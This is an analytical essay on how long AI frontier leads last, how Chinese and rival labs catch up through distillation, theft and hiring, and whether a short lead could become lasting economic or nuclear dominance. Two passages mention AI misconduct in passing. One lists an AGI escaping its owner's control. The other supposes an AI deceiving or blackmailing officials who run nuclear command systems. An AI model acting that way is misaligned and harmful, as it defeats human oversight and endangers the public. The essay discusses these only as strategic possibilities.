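Leading companies already have better models than the ones they sell, partly because they must test a model before releasing it. OpenAI's loss record includes an internal model that was well ahead of GPT-6.2, as thezvi points out.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was skilled at finding weaknesses in software, though selected organisations could use it. By June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. So it kept models of this class off the general market for only about two months, even though it considered Mythos Preview unusually dangerous. If research moves at four times the old speed, two months brings what used to be eight months of progress. At the twofold speed that METR estimates, it brings four.

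Income is a strong reason not to hold a model back for longer. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cites Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's sales at an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July. OpenAI's annual rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to over $40 billion, which the newspaper linked to the release of GPT-5.6. Epoch AI suggests that the year's jump in revenue began when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A company that had kept that model to itself would have missed this growth in revenue.

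The cost of withholding the best model depends on how many customers want it. As the headline of the Financial Times article says, Anthropic's best model has had trouble attracting users, who often prefer something cheaper. If holding it back cost the company a fifth of its sales, six months of withholding would cost $6.5 billion at July's rate. That might seem cheap to a company that believed it was in an intelligence explosion, since it would be protecting years' worth of progress, but it is expensive if it protects only six months' worth.

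The company would also lose its customers' feedback. That matters less for automated research than for most products, because the company uses the research agents itself and can see when they succeed or fail. The loss matters more if the company aims to replace lawyers or run factories.

Companies may withhold their models even if they don't care about secrecy, because the chips that answer customers' questions can also run AI researchers. This second use is growing quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If using chips for AI research becomes worth more to a company than using them to serve customers, it will serve fewer customers or charge them more.

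A government can also withhold a model from only some customers. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. For the United States, this is better than keeping a model off the market, because American customers keep paying while Chinese developers lose access. But a company would lose a lot of foreign business, and anyone with an American front company could try to get around the ban.

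A lab can reveal useful information about a model without releasing it. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its loss record gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Competitors can't use the models, but they now know that large improvements in pretraining are still possible, which helps them decide where to put their own chips and researchers.

Competition between the leaders makes it even harder for them to withhold their best models. If Anthropic held back its best model while OpenAI sold one that was nearly as good, Anthropic would lose customers to OpenAI, and Chinese developers could rent OpenAI's model instead. One company's restraint would therefore do little to preserve the American lead unless the others held back too.

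## How quickly followers have caught up so far

Competition among the leading AI companies has kept their leads short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, first place has passed from one company to another eleven times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The table uses Epoch AI's scores up to the summer of 2026, except in the last two rows, which use later reports. A company that beats its own record keeps its place.

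| Took first place | Company and model | Score | Lead lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 | 126 | 50 weeks |
| February 29, 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus | 127 | 6 weeks |
| April 9, 2024 | OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 10 weeks |
| June 20, 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 12 weeks |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI, o1-mini | 137 | 29 weeks |
| March 31, 2025 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 2 weeks |
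| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | 147 | 31 weeks |
| November 18, 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 3 weeks |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 26 weeks |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162 | about 12 weeks |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 9 weeks |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | rough tie within 8 days |

Latent Space covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch's newsletter of November 11 gave the last two scores. On November 17, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. (Neither model did Epoch's own work well enough to meet the standard it sets for employees.)

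The median lead lasted 12 weeks, but OpenAI held first place for about four-fifths of the time. Anthropic or Google overtook it six times. OpenAI retook the lead within about three months the first five times, and the sixth time it drew level in just over a week.

Some of these changes may be noise. Claude Fable 5 took first place by less than one point, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. Fable 5.2 had a clearer lead, five points over GPT-6 Astra. That was worth about four months of progress, since the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, but the lead lasted about a week because OpenAI had a better model almost ready. A gap in points measures only how far the follower's current product trails, so we can't use it to predict when the next one will arrive.

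The leader also varies with the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics when it came out, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. The software ranking probably matters more for automated AI research. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, not an OpenAI model, at the top of a rival index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

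### China and the open models

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Epoch found that, up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's newer scores suggest that the lag stayed about the same in 2026. A Chinese model first beat GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5 was released. The gap was six months for Gemini 3 Pro and seven for GPT-5.2 Pro. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

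CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. That fits Epoch's score for the same model. But four days before DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Moonshot, another Chinese company, had released a better model, Kimi K2.6, which was only five or six months behind on Epoch's scores. An estimate for one famous company can therefore overstate how far behind China as a whole is.

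Open models are also close to the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three in an estimate from October 2025. It also gives the gap as 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The gap could therefore be read as four months from the lag estimate or about seven from the points.

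The best open models of early 2026 were Chinese, so China can't have been further behind than the open models were. Estimates that put the open models four months behind and China seven months behind differ because they use different methods and cover different periods.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate, finding that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the report found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In January, however, figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026).

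### Why the estimates disagree

Stanford's 2.7% figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like those of chess players. If the top models are rated around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means very little, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing how often each model is expected to win.

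Preferences also measure only what visitors can judge. Two models may answer an everyday question equally well even though only one could prove a difficult theorem. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those earlier gaps appear to be differences in test scores rather than preferences, so the comparison exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed.

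Models eventually get nearly everything right on ordinary tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the mathematics test FrontierMath. A follower that scores 97% next year will look almost equal, even if the leader has moved far ahead by then. A composite such as Epoch's reduces this problem by adding harder tests and giving more credit for passing them.

Developers can also choose tests that suit their models. In July 2026, Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was only a week old, so on Moonshot's own list China had more or less caught up. But on Epoch's index, K3 was almost four points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and still below a score OpenAI had reached in March.

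The measured gap also depends on the date. The day before K3 came out, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index still scored lower than an American model had seven months earlier. The next day, the corresponding figure was a little over four months. Nothing had changed in either country's laboratories overnight, but someone could have made the gap look larger or smaller by choosing which figure to quote.

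All these measures use released models, and the best models may be unreleased. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. OpenAI was first on Epoch's index throughout that period, but Anthropic may have been ahead from February, unless OpenAI was also holding a model back.

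The same uncertainty affects the gap with China. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu predicts a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by the end of 2026, while the think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. If IAPS is right, the Chinese model will come 12 months after Anthropic had Mythos, ten months after Anthropic announced it in April, and eight months after Anthropic began selling a model of the same class.

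Governments also have an interest in these numbers. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying the report made it clear "that American AI dominates". In June 2026, Zvi's *AI #172* reported that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. Even so, CAISI's estimate agrees with Epoch's, which is a good reason to trust it.

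### How followers catch up

Followers do their own research, but they also use what the leader has already shown, published, sold or leaked. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with less effort.

Published ideas are the easiest to use. For example, DeepSeek responded quickly to OpenAI's o1, and it beat o1-mini's score on Epoch's index before Google or Anthropic did. Ideas also spread through research blogs and, according to ChinaTalk, San Francisco house parties. American companies learn from Chinese ones too, especially about efficiency, though in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

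Researchers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has since taken first place from OpenAI four times. Such moves are easy in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Chinese companies benefit less because few Chinese researchers at American institutions have returned to China. But 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and more of them now stay there. The Next Web reports a Stanford finding that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%. If this decline continues, Chinese companies will have less need to hire researchers back from abroad.

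Distillation is the best-documented way for followers to catch up. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed about 16 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Chinese distillers. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million and concentrated on agentic coding. In September Anthropic reported a campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. These totals don't measure how much the Chinese models improved, but the targets fit ChinaTalk's judgement that Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding.

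On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Sinocism's *Sharp China* points out that the complaint wasn't new, and Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, according to Reuters. The newer Chinese reply, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, is that a ban would be an unfair trading practice and would prove that Washington wants technological hegemony.

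That reply is about whether distillation is fair, so it doesn't conflict with the American claim that it happened. But Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes in the model's design, not from distillation, according to Lin Feng in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Both explanations could be partly true, because a company can improve its model's design and also train it on Claude's answers.

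To make distillation harder, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now get 90% to 99% less data as a result. In OpenAI's tests, hired attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%.

But these defences have a large gap. When a customer uses Claude to write software, Claude's commands usually run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record them. A distiller can train on the attempts that passed their tests without seeing the reasoning. Chinese resellers also sell access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the new protections.

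Theft could close a gap faster than any of this. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres for the benefit of Chinese firms. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese company used stolen weights to train or copy a leading model. But Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, partly to protect its weights.

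Rented chips help followers use whatever they learn. Chan, quoted by Lin Feng, expects the new American limits on renting chips to hurt Chinese developers' large training runs for flagship models, and protections against distillation to hurt their smaller updates sooner. The 90-day grace period for existing data centres ends on February 17, 2027, so it's too early to see the full effect.

Finally, repeating a result costs less than getting it first, even if the follower copies or steals nothing. The follower knows which approach worked, so it doesn't have to pay for the leader's failed experiments. It also gets better chips and software for its money. If the cost of reaching a given level falls fourfold a year, as CNAS estimated, a model that cost the leader $1 billion would cost a follower $500 million six months later. ChinaTalk reports that companies pay high prices for new collections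 of training data and practice tasks, which their makers often sell to others for much less a few months later.

### How far behind China would be on its own

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. The larger number starts from the 13-month lead that the Institute for Progress expects from compute alone. The institute estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, based on evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 into smaller models. The remaining gap of about six and a half months is very close to what Epoch measures.

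The close match is less impressive than it looks. If distillation alone explains the whole difference, then published ideas, cheaper data, theft and hiring contribute nothing, yet they should also help China. ChinaTalk recognises this and suspects that fast following saves China somewhat more than six and a half months. If so, either China would be more than 13 months behind on its own, or the institute has overestimated the effect of distillation.

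The 13-month estimate could also be wrong. It assumes that more compute will keep producing progress at the historical rate, and it counts all the compute companies have, although they use much of it to serve customers. Evidence for the effect of distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary a lot. ChinaTalk also thinks American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do, which would add about two months to the measured gap. Its headline figure of six to seven months doesn't include those two months.

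We also can't estimate the effect of blocking one channel by subtracting the months attributed to it. If distillation became impossible, Chinese companies would spend more on their own training data and might rely more on published or stolen methods. The estimate is good evidence that American progress helps China a great deal, but I would not use it to predict that blocking distillation would double the American lead.

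### If the leader slows down

A follower that depends on the leader will probably slow down when the leader does. Whether this happens matters for Amodei's proposal to slow down by no more than the American lead.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing. In the first, American companies limit the compute they use for research or how much they let AI automate it. This would shorten the American lead but probably not end it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. On the institute's figures, a company that gave up half its compute would keep about half of a six-and-a-half-month lead.

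The effect of a bigger cut depends on how copying shortens a lead. Suppose American companies gave up three-quarters of their compute, reducing their advantage from sixteenfold to fourfold. Compute alone would then give them a lead of six and a half months. If copying always takes six and a half months off a lead, theirs would be gone. If copying halves whatever lead there is, they would still be about three months ahead. The present figures fit both rules, and nobody has tested which is right.

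In the second scenario, American companies keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. If they test for an extra six months, Chinese developers have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. The gap between released models might shrink, however, because Chinese companies would keep releasing models while the best American ones were still being tested. A government that judged the race by released models could panic while its companies' real lead was growing. Longer testing wouldn't stop leaks through spies or departing employees.

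A leader that pauses can lose ground even to followers that depend on copying it. If American companies stopped today, a Chinese company seven months behind would still have seven months of American progress to copy, so American companies would lose some of their lead in a short pause. A much longer pause would better test whether Chinese developers could make progress without a leader to copy.

Anthropic's recent pause is too small to be that test. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he called "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters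 think this is slightly too low. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run should start with better methods than it would have had in November.

The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it did this throughout an intelligence explosion, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters think that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The delays add up because each model is used to help build the next, so waiting to use one also delays those that follow.

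These estimates concern when capabilities arrive, so they don't show what happens to Anthropic's position. Even a small delay could move Anthropic out of first place, since three of the eleven completed leads in the table lasted less than six weeks.

### When the lag stays the same and progress speeds up

Before September 2024, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year, and since then it has risen by about 14. A lag of seven months was worth three and a half points at the old rate and is worth about eight at the new one. If China had stayed exactly seven months behind throughout, its deficit in points would have more than doubled. (A point may not represent the same amount of useful ability at 170 as at 130, so this doesn't mean that the American advantage has doubled in practice.)

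A steady lag shows that followers have sped up along with the leader, which is evidence against the idea that American companies had already begun to pull away by 2025. It doesn't show how the followers kept up. They may have become better at research, or they may have had more to copy because the leader was producing more. If they kept up by copying, closing the channels they copy through could make the lag grow quickly.

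When a leader accelerates, the lag in months also takes time to change. Suppose the leader doubles its speed today and a follower seven months behind continues at the old speed. For the next seven months, the follower repeats progress that the leader made before accelerating, and at the same pace, so it stays exactly seven months behind. Over the same period, the difference in what their systems can do doubles. The lag then starts to grow by half a month every month.

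Most of this record comes from before AI did much AI research. Epoch's seven-month average ends in December 2025, when Claude was leading almost none of Anthropic's research. METR has since found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, and Fable 5.2's score of 174 was about six points above Epoch's trend at the time. If that acceleration is real and Chinese companies haven't matched it, their lag would start to grow only with the models they release in 2027.

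## Whether an AI lead can be turned into lasting power

A lead of seven months gives lasting power only if the leader uses it to do something that the follower can't undo after catching up. Disabling an enemy's nuclear missiles might count, and so might growing so rich that the follower never recovers. Selling more software wouldn't count, since the follower could win the customers back.

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes of CNAS assumes that AGI is coming and examines how it would change the balance between the United States and China. He concludes that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance. Its owner would have to find valuable tasks it could do more cheaply than the alternatives. An AI might plan a naval battle better than any admiral, for instance, but a country short of ships could still gain more by buying ships.

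Stokes describes five ways AGI could shift power. It could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over what people around the world read and believe, and produce new military capabilities. It could also escape its owner's control, or upset politics at home and abroad.

Loss of control and political upheaval could easily hurt the leader first, because it would be running AI that nobody had experience controlling and its workers would be the first to lose their jobs to it. Influence over information is also hard to turn into power. In his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon calls it fanciful that AGI could get large majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects better propaganda mostly to make people more divided and less trusting, as social media already has. Distrust might weaken a rival, but distrustful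 people won't follow the leader either.

Stokes divides the future into four phases. Both countries are pursuing AGI, then one is close to it, then only one has it, and finally both do. The leader's opportunity comes in the third phase, which would last about seven months if China's usual lag continued. But the follower could start to respond in the second phase. Il Quotidiano del Sud lists the options that Stokes considers for a United States that is falling behind, which run from diplomacy and a faster American programme to spying, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, bombing. (The South China Morning Post reported this as a call to consider military strikes, and Stokes had to explain that he had analysed them without recommending them.)

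Stokes doubts that bombing would work, because AGI might run in many places or move elsewhere. He advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. American intelligence agencies haven't been organised for that kind of work for decades, so they would have to start early. A follower that was good at stealing and had enough chips could make the third phase very short.

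### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose two countries start with equal incomes, and AI lets one of them grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%. After ten years, the ratio between their incomes is:

(1.30 ÷ 1.05)^10 ≈ 8.5

The leader becomes 8.5 times as rich as its rival without fighting anyone, but only if the difference in growth lasts ten years. If the rival gets the same AI after seven months and also starts growing by 30% a year, the leader ends up only 13% richer.

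In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains how a temporary lead might keep growing anyway. At present, a country can't use its output to make more workers, except slowly, by raising children. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson therefore expects growth to speed up as an economy gets bigger, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. He illustrates the idea with this equation:

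output after t years = Y ÷ (1 − kYt)

Here Y is the country's starting output, and k sets how strongly the size of an economy affects its growth. Let k be 0.05, and suppose that one country starts with an output of 2 and another with an output of 1. At first the larger economy grows at a rate of 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. Both countries have the same technology throughout, and the larger one pulls ahead only because it started out larger. (The equation stops making sense in the tenth year, when it gives the larger country an infinite output.)

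Trade complicates this because the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States that far. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Since eight times a 25% share would exceed 100%, he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. If the United States grew by 30% a year and everyone else by 5%, it would pass half of world output in just over five years.

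The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output, so they could try to outgrow everyone else together. But an ally might worry that its partners would later leave it behind in the same way. If 51 equal partners can outgrow 49 others, 26 of them can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this, but that seems optimistic when so much money would be at stake.

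No country can make everything it needs. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its current level. At 30% annual growth, a country would need more than four years to recover. If its output doubled every week, as he thinks might eventually be possible, it would need 11 days. Cutting off trade is therefore a terrible idea at the growth rates we know, and makes sense only for a country that already has a far more powerful economy.

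Davidson gives more weight to the objection that technology spreads than to these other objections. The leader has to invent new technology, while other countries can copy, steal or reverse-engineer it. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. If an American AI told workers in Germany how to build better robots using German machines, those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation of robots they built. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Davidson thinks it would do so only if a small group had seized power or if it wanted to exclude authoritarian countries such as China.

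A commenter on the LessWrong post *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that people leak and spy at human speed, so copying wouldn't keep up with a leader making progress 100 times faster than normal. This is a good answer to an objection based on spies and departing employees, but it is less convincing against Davidson's German example, where the leader's own AI does the teaching and can do it at machine speed.

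Davidson's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to China than to the whole world. The American government already blocks some sales to China, and American companies could still sell to everyone else. Even so, Davidson is unsure whether an American-led bloc could keep enough technology to itself to reach 90% of world output.

He adds that a leader could use space to make a temporary advantage permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country had 90% of world output when it became practical to collect the rest of that energy, it could claim at least 90% of it and keep those resources after other countries had caught up in technology. But the leader would have to be far ahead already, or be able to stop others from claiming their share.

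### Power stations, factories and minerals

A country whose economy grew by 30% a year for ten years would end up producing nearly 14 times as much. Even if it halved the electricity used per unit of output, it would need about seven times as much electricity. For the United States, that would be roughly three times what China generates now. AI could design the power stations quickly, but building them would still require mining copper and pouring concrete.

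Davidson guesses that after AGI the world's machines and buildings could double about once a year. At that rate, a country with a seven-month head start would have about 50% more of them than an otherwise equal rival by the time the rival started. That is a useful advantage but far from economic domination. A lead of months matters much less in industry than in research because factories take longer to multiply than software takes to improve.

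Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while everyone else has about $400 trillion worth. The company would pass everyone else in nine months if its holdings doubled every month, but would need almost nine years if they doubled every year, and it would probably lose its monopoly on the best AI long before then. He later added that the company's chances look better if an intelligence explosion in software comes first, since the AI would then be much better at designing machines that copy themselves.

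The leader would also need things that its rivals control, such as China's rare earths or America's chips. Restrictions on these might do more damage in a fast-growing economy than they do now, because a factory that can double its output in a year loses more from a year's delay. The leader would eventually get around the restrictions with new mines and substitutes, which AI could help to find.

Like RAND's economic model, Davidson's argument leaves out war. A country that expected to fall permanently behind could threaten to fight while it still had a chance. It might not need to if it had nuclear weapons. As Fearon points out, North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, a country that became 8.5 times as rich as its neighbour could usually build an army that the neighbour could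 not resist. Now it can't overpower a nuclear-armed neighbour that way unless it finds a way to neutralise the weapons.

### Defeating a nuclear-armed rival

A leader would have to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or stop them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. Fearon thinks AGI couldn't do either reliably, and he thinks the same of superintelligence.

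**Submarines and mobile missiles.** The attacker would have to find all of a rival's missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles and destroy them at nearly the same time, along with any bombers in the air and weapons in deep bunkers. AI could get much more out of satellite and underwater sensor data. But thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to perform as planned, in an operation nobody could rehearse at full scale.

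The defender can make the search harder by adding decoys. Fearon cites a 2023 book in which Edward Geist argues that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its software. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships that hunt submarines couldn't follow.

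If a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, two will survive on average. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A success rate of 99.9% would raise this to 82%, but the attacker could not test whether its true rate was 99.9% or 95%.

**Command systems.** An attacker might try to block the launch order instead of destroying the weapons. Countries already keep much of their nuclear command equipment disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to do this more thoroughly as AI gets better at hacking. Some messages have to travel by radio, but encryption and printed code tables could protect them. Even if an attack succeeded, the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system came back.

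An AI could try to get past these defences by deceiving or blackmailing the people who run the system. Fearon says he doesn't know what a country could do against an AI able to brainwash its officers and leaders. He adds that such an AI would cause so many other problems that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five.

**Defending against the weapons that remain.** Fearon thinks missile defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. The other side can build missiles that change course unpredictably and surround real warheads with cheap decoys. It can also use weapons other than missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead a very long way, apparently partly because it feared American missile defences. A country could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers do with drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled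 drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

In the example with 200 weapons, if a missile shield stops 90% of whatever survives the first strike, each weapon has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is 18%. This figure assumes that the failures are independent, which they might not be. If the attacker has misunderstood one type of submarine, it could miss every submarine of that type.

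Fearon's best argument is that the attacker couldn't know the odds. A superintelligence might be able to plan an attack that would work, but a president would have to risk losing several cities based on its assurance. Other specialists also expect political and military realities to limit what AGI can do. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that neither smarter decisions nor faster ones would be as revolutionary as they sound. It concludes that policymakers who accepted this would have little reason to race in secret or start a preventive war.

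His argument is weaker on timing, because it relies heavily on the defender's ability to respond, and some responses are slow. A country can disperse its trucks and deploy decoys fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes a decade or more. If the leader gained ten years' worth of military technology in one year, a rival might not finish its countermeasures in time. Building new sensors and interceptors would take the leader time too, but the rival might not find out about these systems until late.

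Fearon is also too confident about superintelligence. He says we can't usefully define something we can't conceive of, so it's hard to see how he can rule out what a superintelligence might do. He does identify some limits that would apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result beforehand. But that doesn't show that an AI couldn't find a submarine.

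A country leading in AI could benefit even if it couldn't disarm its rival completely. Fearon compares a conventional conflict between great powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster. If AI reduced the damage that the leading country expected from a nuclear war, it could accept more risk in a crisis. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

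Mistaken beliefs could cause the same crisis. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it's true. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might attack while they still worked. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive attacks, based on developments that made the Cold War more stable. If neither side could gain much by striking first, neither would need to rush into an attack.

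An AI lead could produce lasting gains that fall well short of world domination. Fearon accepts that, despite nuclear deterrence, AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. His example is China using better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If China took Taiwan during a seven-month lead, it might still hold the island after the lead had gone.

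### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 29, 1949. For those four years, only the United States had a weapon that could destroy cities, and no other country could retaliate in kind.

Despite its monopoly on atomic bombs, the United States at first had too few to be sure of winning a war. According to official figures published later, it had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the spring of 1947 none was assembled and ready to use, and in 1948 the country had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

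Soviet spies shortened the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, passed on detailed plans, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as a country that stole an AI model today would still need chips to run it. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one the next month.

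The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, consolidated communist governments across Eastern Europe, and supported a communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones it sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. The Western powers overcame the blockade by flying in food and coal, and the Soviet Union lifted it in May 1949.

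Soviet troops left northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians haven't found one. The atomic bomb may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and it probably made Western European governments more willing to resist Soviet demands. We can't tell how much of this would have happened without the bomb.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb, but there were military reasons not to. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

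Americans also had moral and political reasons not to attack. They had just finished one world war, and most did not want to start another by killing millions of people in a country that hadn't attacked them. In 1950 the government's main strategy review rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. An authoritarian government with the same monopoly might have decided differently.

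This history is good evidence that a country can have a lead that looks decisive and fail to turn it into control. The United States kept its lead in the number of nuclear weapons long after it lost its monopoly. In 1960 it still had more than ten times as many as the Soviet Union, but it couldn't control the Soviet government.

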